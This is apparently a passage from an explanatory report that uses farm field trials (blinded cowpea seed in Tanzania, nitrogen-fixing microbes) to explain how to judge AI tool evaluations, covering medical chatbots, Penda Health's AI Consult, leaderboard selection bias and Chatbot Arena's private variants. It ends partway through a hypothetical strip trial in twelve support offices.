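Whether a tight budget makes a score wrong depends on what the evaluator claims. Kirgis and colleagues explain that a token limit is a flaw in a test meant to show what an agent can do at all. A score that describes one agent at one budget can be accurate and still not apply to a customer who spends more or less. OpenAI publishes the best score from any effort setting, which can overstate the performance a customer gets from a cheaper setting. Scores at several budgets, with the cost of each, would let customers find the one closest to their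 own use.

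## Who uses the product and how much help they get

Two offices can buy the same AI model, run it at the same effort setting and get different results because their staff use it differently. Results from farm products also depend on the people using them. In the Kenyan trials, careful weeding helped raise the measured gain from fertilizer.

A product can perform worse in ordinary use than in trials because ordinary users may handle it less skilfully than trial staff, who have had training and practice. Results can also differ because people may change how hard they work when they know they have the new product. A farmer who believes her seed is better may give it her best soil, so the harvest reflects the soil as well as the seed.

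### The cowpea experiment in Tanzania

Medical researchers guard against such changes in behaviour by *blinding* a trial, so that patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill. In a *double-blind* trial, the staff who deal with the patients don't know either. Blinding is rarely possible with farm products because farmers can usually see what they are using. But in *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014) ran an open trial and a double-blind trial of cowpea seed side by side in the Morogoro region of Tanzania in 2011.

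Researchers chose 583 households at random and assigned each to one of four groups. Every household received either traditional seed or Tumaini, an improved variety that had yielded more in earlier trials. In the open trial, farmers knew which seed they had. In the double-blind trial, the person handing out the bags didn't know which seed each contained and told farmers it could be either.

The two types looked alike, except that the improved seed came dusted with a purple powder that protects it from insects. The researchers therefore dusted the traditional seed too. When they handed out the bags, 96% of farmers in the double-blind trial said they didn't know which type they had. Farmers had to plant all the seed on one plot, and they kept the harvest after the researchers had weighed it. These were the average harvests in kilograms:

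| | Traditional seed | Improved seed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trial | 7.24 | 9.87 | 2.63 |
| Double-blind trial | 9.40 | 9.91 | 0.51 |

In the open trial, the improved seed produced 36% more than the traditional seed. (The paper's text gives 27% because it divides the difference by the larger harvest.) In the double-blind trial it produced only 5% more, which was not significant. Farmers with improved seed harvested about the same amount in both trials. The gain shrank because farmers with traditional seed harvested more when they didn't know which seed they had.

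Farmers who knew they had traditional seed planted it on smaller plots than farmers in the double-blind trial, averaging 284 square metres against 349, which crowded the plants. In the open trial, 67% of farmers with improved seed used good soil, compared with 47% of those with traditional seed. But when Bulte and colleagues adjusted for plot size, soil, labour and other inputs, the estimated effect of effort hardly changed. A researcher using an ordinary farm survey to correct an open trial would therefore have missed most of that effect.

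The double-blind trial was too small to rule out a gain from the improved seed. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2.4 to 3.4 kilograms for that gain, which includes the 2.63 kilograms found in the open trial.

The researchers also had no harvest figure for 260 of the 583 households, mostly because 163 never planted the seed. In the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, the economist Berk Özler, commenting on a 2012 draft, argued that households without a harvest should count as zero. Farmers who aren't sure what seed they have may be less willing to plant it, so leaving out households without a harvest could hide part of the response. If failed and unplanted crops count as zero, the published figures give a gain of about 1.8 kilograms in the open trial and 0.9 in the double-blind one, so blinding halves the gain instead of almost eliminating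 it. The gain in the open trial remains significant, but the difference between the two groups with traditional seed does not.

Özler also doubted that the disguise worked. Local sellers used the purple powder on improved seed, so farmers in the double-blind trial may have guessed that they had the improved type. That would explain why they did as well as farmers who knew they had it. Most said they didn't know which type they had, but a farmer who is unsure can still be hopeful enough to choose a bigger plot.

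### Why extra effort is partly a bias and partly a benefit

Bulte and colleagues use a simple model to separate the effects. In an open trial:

measured gain = *S* + *E* + *I*

Here *S* is how much the improved seed adds to the harvest with the farmer's usual care, and *E* is how much extra care would add with any seed. The last term, *I*, is the additional harvest gained because the improved seed responds better to extra care than the traditional seed does.

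The seed's real contribution is *S* + *I*. A farmer who buys improved seed knows she has it, and if extra weeding is worth the effort with that seed, she is right to weed more. But *E* is a bias because she could have gotten that part of the harvest by taking more care of her old seed.

In a double-blind trial, farmers in both groups take the same care on average, so *E* cancels out. But the trial can also miss part of *I*, because farmers who think they may have traditional seed may make less effort. Suppose *S* is 1 kilogram, *E* is 1 and *I* is 0.6, and farmers in the double-blind trial make half the extra effort. The open trial measures a gain of 2.6 kilograms and the double-blind trial measures 1.3, while the real contribution is 1.6. If extra effort helps both kinds of seed, the real contribution lies between the two results.

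An open trial can also understate a product's benefit. Bulte and colleagues note that farmers who hear that a variety resists pests may stop looking for them. Similarly, a clerk who hears that an AI tool is very accurate may check its work less carefully, so the trial could show less benefit than the tool would add with normal checking.

Özler argued that policymakers need the open result, since no government would hand out seed without saying what it was. That is reasonable if farmers keep behaving the same way and their effort takes little away from other work. But time and good soil used for cowpeas can't be used for other crops, so household income may rise less than the cowpea harvest. The effort may not last either. Of the farmers given improved seed, 58% said their harvest was no better than the year before, and Bulte and colleagues expect them to put less into the crop next time.

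Clerks know whether they have an AI tool, but their employer can keep this from the people who grade their work. It could also compare two versions of a tool without telling staff which is newer. To find out whether extra effort explains a gain, the employer would have to record how long staff with and without the tool spend on each job, and do so again once the novelty has worn off.

### Medical chatbots and the public

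People may not get the right answer from a language model even when it can give one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how often this happened with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

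The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

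People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

Some of the information never reached the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the rate when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's opening message left out necessary information in 16. The user supplied more later in seven of those.

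Users also failed to pick out the correct conditions from the models' responses. The responses included 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. In users' final lists, 38.7% of conditions were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Inconsistent responses made choosing harder. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

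Exam questions and simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. Models scored above 80% on medical exam questions about some scenarios in which fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but its results for each scenario were unrelated to how people did at this task.

The participants acted out scenarios for £2.25, so people with real symptoms might try harder, or might panic. The experiment also used old models, because it ran from August to October 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated it with members of the public and 2026 models. Users might get better questions from a newer model, but they would still have to understand and trust its answer.

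More recent tests often leave out the user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases under varying conditions. In 52% of emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that such failure rates also depend on the test's format. The written cases in both papers cannot show how often a worried parent would describe the right symptoms.

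People with medical training can gain a lot from using a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Nearly all had used language models before. But much of the gain may come from the choice of cases. In one, about a blood vessel disease, 85.3% of students with a model were right and none of the others were, whereas Bean and colleagues used common conditions that many people already recognise. Medical training doesn't guarantee a gain either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays.

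Designers can also make a tool less dependent on its user's skill. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China. It interviewed patients about their medical history before they saw a specialist and wrote a report for the specialist, so patients didn't have to choose among possible diagnoses. The researchers had designed it with patients and health workers, and included features for people who read poorly.

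The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with staff help or go without. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used it alone and 4.41 for those without it. Staff help made no significant difference. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading each report, so their net saving was roughly a minute per patient. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which was longer than the consultation time it saved. The trial measured time and people's experience of the consultation, so it doesn't contradict Bean and colleagues' finding about diagnosis. It does show that ordinary patients can use a chatbot without help if it asks the questions.

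### From a pilot to a rollout

A developer's pilot can have advantages that a later rollout lacks. The customer may choose enthusiastic staff to test the tool, and the developer's engineers may be there to fix problems, adjust the prompts and fit the tool into the daily routine. When the customer gives the tool to everyone, less interested colleagues start using it and the engineers may no longer be there.

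Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that uses a language model to look for mistakes in clinicians' notes and decisions. With the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

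Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. In testing, some advice arrived after the clinician had told the patient what would happen next, so the team moved the checks earlier. Engineers also fixed a fault that could cause a new red alert when a clinician closed one. The model raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so the team added examples to the prompt to make it more lenient. Penda used GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly enough for clinicians to act on the advice.

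The redesign alone changed little in the first month. The effect grew after Penda began coaching clinicians and asking some to promote the tool to colleagues. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also seem to have learned from it, because the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Coaching and redesign had helped clinicians make better use of the model, but the researchers, mainly from Penda and OpenAI, found no significant difference in how many patients later said they felt no better.

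A later trial at the same chain was closer to an ordinary rollout. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, and added no incentives or enforcement to make them use it. Patients and the doctors who judged the main outcome didn't know which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan.

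Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 was also consistent with no effect. A panel of doctors reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%.

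Korom and colleagues counted errors in records, while Agweyu and colleagues mainly measured what happened to patients. Records improved in both studies and neither found a significant improvement in patients' health, so the results don't show that the pilot's gain disappeared in routine use. The later trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Penda's existing quality checks may also have left less room for improvement than at other clinics.

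Another chain could copy Penda's software, but it would have to do its own coaching and rewrite the parts of the prompt that describe Kenyan guidelines and Penda's practices. An office planning a rollout can estimate how much such support matters with a simple calculation:

average gain = share of jobs on which staff use the tool × gain on each of those jobs

If volunteers use a tool on 90% of invoices and save 5 minutes each time, they save 4.5 minutes per invoice on average. If the whole staff uses it on 60% and saves 3 minutes each time, the average saving falls to 1.8 minutes, even though the model and the invoices are the same.

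### Evaluating farm-advice chatbots

Developers of chatbots that advise farmers have begun to evaluate the model separately from the system and organisation around it. *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues) describes three levels of evaluation. At the model level, evaluators check whether the answers are correct. At the system level, they check whether farmers can find, understand and use the answers. At the process level, they examine how the organisation manages risks and when human experts step in.

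A product can fail for ordinary reasons even when its model is correct. Users of an app from Precision Development, which works with governments on digital tools for farmers, had trouble finding the temperature, price and language functions because they tapped the text labels instead of the buttons. A benchmark of farming questions would not have detected this problem.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A farmer can phone and ask in Swahili when to plant her beans. Software turns her speech into text, translates it into English and fetches a weather forecast. A language model then writes an answer from planting guides. The software translates the answer and reads it to her 5 to 8 seconds after she asks. A mistake in transcription or translation can spoil the advice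 even if the model gives a perfect answer to the question it receives.

In a survey of more than 800 users, farmers were more willing to recommend these services than users of other digital farm services had been. But a third said the information wasn't easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. Since 30% of those surveyed had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, the problem is probably worse among farmers in general. Of those who hadn't acted on the advice, half said they lacked the money or supplies.

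The survey had no control group, unlike the RiceAdvice trial in Nigeria, so it doesn't show whether the advice raised yields. Precision Development recommends fixing usability problems through quick rounds of testing with farmers, but considers a randomised trial or similar evaluation essential before a large rollout.

Human advisers do some of the work that Bean and colleagues' participants had to do themselves. For *Grounding AI in practice*, Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju held discussions with about 30 extension officers from seven African countries. The officers described building trust through small talk and asking follow-up questions until they understood a farmer's problem. But many countries have only about one officer for every 5,000 farmers, when the recommended ratio is one for every 500. If no officer visits a farmer, a chatbot is best compared with the advice she already gets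 from neighbours, the radio or the shop that sells her seed.

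## Which results reach the buyer

A farmer who gets her advice from a shop sees the trial results that the shop or the manufacturer chooses to show her. The selection may be misleading even if each result is accurate, because a seller with forty trials can print the best five. The seller also chooses the control and how to summarise the results. Public researchers and manufacturers have argued for several years over such choices in trials of microbes that supply crops with nitrogen.

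### Sixty-one trials of nitrogen-fixing microbes

Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants can't use it until something converts it into a form such as ammonia. Bacteria in the roots of soybeans do this, and companies now sell other bacteria to do it for maize and wheat. Farmers put them on the seed, in the planting furrow or on the leaves. The conversion takes a lot of energy, which the bacteria must get from organic matter in the soil or from the plant.

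Sellers of nitrogen-fixing microbes claimed that farmers who used them could apply up to 50 pounds less nitrogen an acre, depending on the product. Researchers at public universities in ten states tested this by growing crops at various nitrogen rates with and without the microbes. Franzen, Camberato and colleagues (2023) summarised 61 of these trials, 53 of them on maize, in *Performance of Selected Commercially Available Asymbiotic N-fixing Products*. They found no significant yield increase in 59 of the 61.

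Even in the two successes, the product replaced well under 50 pounds of nitrogen. At Waseca, Minnesota, in 2020, Pivot Bio's ProveN added 9 bushels an acre. Maize with ProveN and 125 pounds of nitrogen yielded as much as maize with 145 pounds and no ProveN, so the product replaced about 20 pounds. In Missouri the same year, Azotic's Envita added 6 bushels an acre, the equivalent of about 12 pounds of nitrogen.

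Chance alone would produce about as many successes. If a product has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will still show a significant gain in about one trial in 40, or one or two trials out of 61. At the 10% level, which some of the universities used, it would be about three.

The 61 trials also took place in fewer than 61 fields. Two products were tested at each of four sites in North Dakota, which count as eight trials, and one experiment in Michigan counts as three. A dry spell at one of these sites could therefore affect more than one result.

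### The manufacturers' replies and the missing control

For *Do N-Fixing Biological Products Work?*, Jenkins asked the manufacturers to respond. Corteva cited a two-year analysis of more than 300 field trials of its product Utrisha N. The company argued that the universities would need a comparable amount of pooled data to account for differences in weather, soil and pests. It also described Utrisha N as a supplement to fertilizer, not a substitute.

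Azotic reported an average increase of 8 bushels an acre, "80% of the time". If the 8 bushels is the average of the successful trials only, the overall average is lower. For example, if the other 20% lost an average of 5 bushels an acre, the overall average would be 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 5.4 bushels. Azotic also said that spraying Envita on the leaves gives the most consistent results, but 12 of the 13 university trials of Envita on maize applied it in the furrow.

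The two sides also disagreed about nitrogen rates. Dave Franzen of North Dakota State University told Jenkins that some companies had urged the researchers to test at 160 to 200 pounds an acre. He thought lower rates made a better test, because a crop with plenty of nitrogen benefits little from more.

Pivot Bio told Jenkins that its product could replace up to 40 pounds of fertilizer while maintaining yield. Testing this requires comparing the farmer's usual rate, a lower rate with the microbe, and the same lower rate without it. Dan Kaiser of the University of Minnesota pointed out that many companies' comparisons leave out the last of these, the control that would show what the microbe added.

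*Nebraska Growers Put Pivot Bio to the Test Via On-Farm Research Studies* (Thompson, Lexow and colleagues, 2022) describes a strip trial on a Nebraska farm in which Don Batie grew maize with 225 and 190 pounds of nitrogen, each with and without ProveN. He found no significant difference among the four treatments. Someone who compared only 190 pounds plus ProveN with 225 pounds alone could have reported, truthfully, that yield held up with 35 pounds less fertilizer. But yield also held up at 190 pounds without ProveN, so Batie could apparently have saved the 35 pounds without buying the product.

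Another Nebraska farmer, Kevin Kudera, saw a small advantage for ProveN on his first pass with the combine. By the end of the harvest, his four replicates averaged the same yield with and without it. If he had stopped after one pass, he would have had a favourable result to tell his neighbours about.

### Counting significant results and pooling the gains

Franzen compared the two successes in 61 trials to poor odds in Las Vegas. Statisticians call this kind of tally *vote counting*. It can miss a small gain because most single trials lack the statistical power to detect one.

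Suppose a product adds 2 bushels an acre everywhere, and each trial measures the gain with a standard error of 5 bushels. The measured gain will be significant only if luck raises it to about 10 bushels, which happens in 6% of trials. The chance of getting two or fewer significant gains in 61 trials is nearly 30%. But averaging the 61 gains reduces the standard error to 5/√61 = 0.64 bushels, and a 2-bushel average would then be clearly different from zero.

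Trials with the same standard error would detect a gain of 8 bushels much more often, about 36% of the time. At that rate, nearly five of the 13 maize trials of Envita would have detected it, but only one did. The university results are therefore fairly strong evidence against a gain of 8 bushels from Envita in the furrow, but weak evidence against a gain of 2.

Vote counting also throws away the size and direction of each result. Franzen and colleagues give these average maize yields, in bushels an acre:

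| Trial | Product | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska (11 farm trials) | ProveN or ProveN 40 | 234 | 235 | +1 |
| Indiana | Envita | 134 | 136 | +2 |
| Michigan | Envita | 148 | 147 | −1 |
| Michigan | Utrisha | 148 | 137 | −11 |
| Michigan | ProveN 40 | 148 | 137 | −11 |
| Le Sueur, Minnesota | Envita | 191 | 182 | −9 |

All of these count simply as trials without a yield increase, although the loss at Le Sueur was significant at the 10% level. The 11-bushel differences in Michigan were not significant, so an 11-bushel gain there probably would not have been significant either.

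Corteva was right that the results needed to be pooled, since the universities had combined trials only within single states. Nebraska's combined gain of 1 bushel was not significant, but without a confidence interval it's unclear whether the trials there rule out a gain of 2 or 3. A full analysis would pool each product's trials separately, because the products contain different bacteria and a good result for one is weak evidence that another works.

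### Where the microbes helped

Some of the best evidence for the microbes comes from the University of Illinois, which also contributed several of the unsuccessful trials. *Gene-edited soil bacteria could provide third source of nitrogen for corn production* describes three seasons of trials of ProveN and ProveN 40 at five nitrogen rates, funded by the US Department of Agriculture. The microbes raised yield by 2 bushels an acre on average, and by 4 at moderate nitrogen rates. The researchers traced nitrogen isotopes to show that the extra nitrogen in the plants came from the air.

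These results support the claim that the microbes work, but not the claim that they replace 40 pounds of fertilizer. The microbes supplied the equivalent of 35 pounds during early growth, but this had fallen to about 10 by the end of the season. They were also much less effective without any fertilizer, because a plant starved of nitrogen can't make the sugars that feed them. This partly supports the companies' objection to tests at very low nitrogen rates.

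North Dakota State University's *Five site-years of nitrogen fixing biologicals in spring wheat* reports later trials of Envita and Utrisha, run from 2023 to 2025 with six replicates of each treatment. The wheat responded to fertilizer in four of the five trials, and the microbes raised yield in one of those four, at Carrington in 2024. On plots there that received 60 pounds of nitrogen, Utrisha added 5.4 bushels an acre and Envita added 11. Neither helped on plots without added nitrogen.

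At Carrington that year, wheat yield rose in a straight line up to the highest fertilizer rate, so the crop was short of nitrogen all season. The researchers suggest that plants short of nitrogen may feed the bacteria more. But they proposed this after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit well with an earlier trial at Oakes, North Dakota, in 2022, where maize also responded to nitrogen in a straight line but neither product helped. New trials on fields short of nitrogen could test the idea properly.

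### What a 90% win rate leaves out

Pivot Bio (2026) reported much better results for a newer product, ProveN G3. In 134 trials in 2025, 129 growers used an average of 33 pounds less nitrogen per acre and harvested 2.1 bushels more than with their standard practice. The company said the product came out ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, nearly double the win rate of two years before.

The yield gain is plausible because it's close to what the University of Illinois found for the earlier products. But the control was the grower's standard practice, so the comparison didn't test the lower nitrogen rate without the microbe. If nitrogen costs 60 cents a pound and maize sells for $5 a bushel, the saved fertilizer is worth $19.80 an acre and the extra grain $10.50. Some farmers could therefore have had about two-thirds of the benefit without the product. Cutting nitrogen alone would rarely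 raise yield, so the extra 2.1 bushels may come from the microbe or from the management practices that Pivot Bio now recommends with it.

A win rate also doesn't show the size of the gains and losses. Suppose one product gains 1 bushel on nine farms and loses 12 on the tenth, while another gains 10 bushels on six farms and loses 3 on the other four. The first has a 90% win rate but loses 0.3 bushels on average, while the second has a 60% win rate and gains 4.8.

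Pivot Bio did not specify in its announcement whether a win means more grain or more profit. If it means more grain and the gains follow a bell curve, a 90% win rate with an average gain of 2.1 bushels implies a standard deviation of only 1.6 bushels across the trials. Farm trials are rarely that consistent, since errors in measuring the strips can alone cause that much variation. A 90% win rate based on profit would be easier to explain, because savings on fertilizer could make a trial a win even if it produced slightly less grain.

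A product with no effect would win on yield about half the time, so the earlier rate, presumably somewhat above 45%, would have been no better than chance. Pivot Bio attributes the improvement to what it has learned from growers about using its products. It also publishes its field data online, where buyers can look up the margins.

### Why the best of several results looks too good

A seller who reports every trial of a product can still overstate its performance by testing several versions and selling the one with the best result. A test score is the version's true performance plus some error, and the error has usually raised the highest score.

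Suppose an AI developer makes ten variants of a model that are all equally good, and tests each one with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the centre. The winner will therefore look about 2 × 1.54 = 3.1 points better than it is. More variants make the problem worse, but only slowly:

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the winner (points) |
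|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

The table assumes that each variant's luck is independent. But variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together, and one variant is less likely to outscore the others by luck. To account for this, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, multiply the expected overstatement by the square root of 1 minus the correlation between variants. For five variants of a small Qwen model, they estimated a correlation of 0.46 if a new test drew different questions, and 0.92 if it drew different subjects in one part of the test. With those correlations, the best of ten variants would look 2.3 or 0.9 points too good, instead of 3.1.

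Choosing the best variant also helps when the variants differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the error, the highest-scoring of ten variants beats the average by about 4.4 points. Half of that lead is luck, so the buyer gets a model about 2.2 points better than the average variant, with a score about 2.2 points too high. Testing the chosen model again on new questions would remove the overstatement and keep the improvement.

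Buyers create a similar problem when they pick the top model on a leaderboard, even if each developer submits only one. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this problem. They drew random sets of tasks from a benchmark thousands of times and ranked the models on each set. They then measured how much higher each set's top model scored on that set than on the whole benchmark, and scaled this difference to the benchmark's full size.

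Two of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified shared the lead at 79.2%, a score that Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 points too high. That error is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025. Eleven other models scored too close to the leaders to be separated from them. Across 14 benchmarks, the overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues tested their method by choosing winners on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Their correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

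Small leads are often uncertain even without the effect of selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers to their own question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested several private variants there and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

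To test how much luck alone could change a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena was right, since with intervals of about 20 points either side, the scores of identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can submit two copies and keep the better score benefits from that noise.

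The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues simulated picking the best of many variants, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, fading towards zero as new votes came in. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of votes against the other model, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

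Arena's estimate seems more realistic for the gain from luck alone. A developer can gain more by testing variants that differ substantially, and Singh and colleagues got scores of 1,097 and 1,059 for two versions of a larger model. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, according to its *FAQ*.

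Meta also listed a different model from the one people could download, so a buyer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would not have received the model that earned it. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's statement that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that offers early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 of 243 models had disappeared from voting with little or no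 notice.

The new votes remove most of the luck from the score. But developers can still test several variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and the scores of the variants they don't release remain private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer. Without the private scores, a buyer can't tell whether the released model was a typical result of the developer's work or the best of 27.

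### Two scores for o3

A developer can also choose among results for a single model. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model solved 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025). Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but the higher one drew more attention. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better tools around the model. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. It's unclear how much each difference contributed to the 15-point gap.

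Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath's development and, as Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes, has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Despite OpenAI's funding, Epoch published a score well below the company's headline figure.

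### Copied scores and missing settings

A new model's score is more informative next to its rivals' scores, provided that all the models were tested under the same setup. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In eight reports, the developers reran the rival models under one setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight reports included some third-party evaluation.

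When a developer copies a rival's score instead of testing the rival's model, the difference between the scores includes everything else the two testers did differently, as it would if a field trial used a neighbour's field as the control. Sometimes a developer can't run a rival's model, but Türkoğlu recommends that developers at least mark which scores they copied. Language models classified the 40 reports and no person has checked the classifications, so the counts may be slightly off. The sample also excludes models released without a linked paper, which probably have even less documentation.

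Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks to measure how much the setup can affect scores. One benchmark's software stopped reading a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning before it reaches an answer, so the software recorded empty answers. Fixing this and giving the model enough room to finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

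That was an extreme case, and most differences were far smaller. When Berriche and colleagues changed only the rule for finding the answer in a model's output, the scores of half the affected models changed by no more than 1.3 points. Small changes can still reorder models with similar scores. Under a common setup, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

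Buyers can rarely check for such problems because the test settings are missing from the published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length or the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Records for tests of AI agents never included the limits on how much work the agent could do, although looser limits can raise an agent's score considerably.

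Developers' results had the least detail. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported a model's result on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have published the settings in documents that the database didn't capture, but a buyer would still have to find those documents.

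Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. But for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database, only one party had reported a score, so a buyer had no second result to compare it with.

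## Testing AI tools in the workplace with the strip-trial design

A buyer who has only the developer's result can test the tool on their own work. A strip trial suits this because it needs no research station, only a way to use the tool for some of the work and not for the rest. Few sources apply the farm design directly to offices, so the adaptation below is an inference, but researchers have already run AI trials with the same main parts.

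### From fields to offices

| On the farm | In the workplace |
|---|---|
| Strip | One task, or all the work of one shift, worker or office over a set time |
| Block | A group of similar tasks, or neighbouring weeks in one office |
| Control | The same kind of work done as staff do it now |
| Harvest | Finished work that meets the office's standard, for a given amount of staff time |
| Season | The time of year, with its workload, and the version of the tool |

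The most important choice is whether a strip is a task, a worker or an office. If it is a task, the firm gets many comparisons quickly, but each worker has to switch the tool on and off all day. If it is a worker, people with the tool may share its output with colleagues who don't have it. Using whole offices avoids that problem, but few firms have many offices.

Output is harder to define for some jobs than for others. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, points out that software teams have no standard unit of output, because features and bugs vary in size. Counting finished changes can also miss extra review work and bugs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites activity records from 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change grew several times faster than those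 gains.

Such records can't replace a trial, since they have no control. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret data from a system in use. The contract sets out the claim, the outcome, how much the system was used, and what they are comparing the system with. A strip trial's protocol serves the same purpose.

### A trial in twelve offices

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that drafts replies for customer-support staff, and claims that each person resolves 6 more requests a day with it. A firm has twelve support offices, where each person now resolves about 40 requests a day and always has more waiting. The firm runs an eight-week trial in four blocks of two weeks. In each block, each office has the assistant for one week and works without it for the other.

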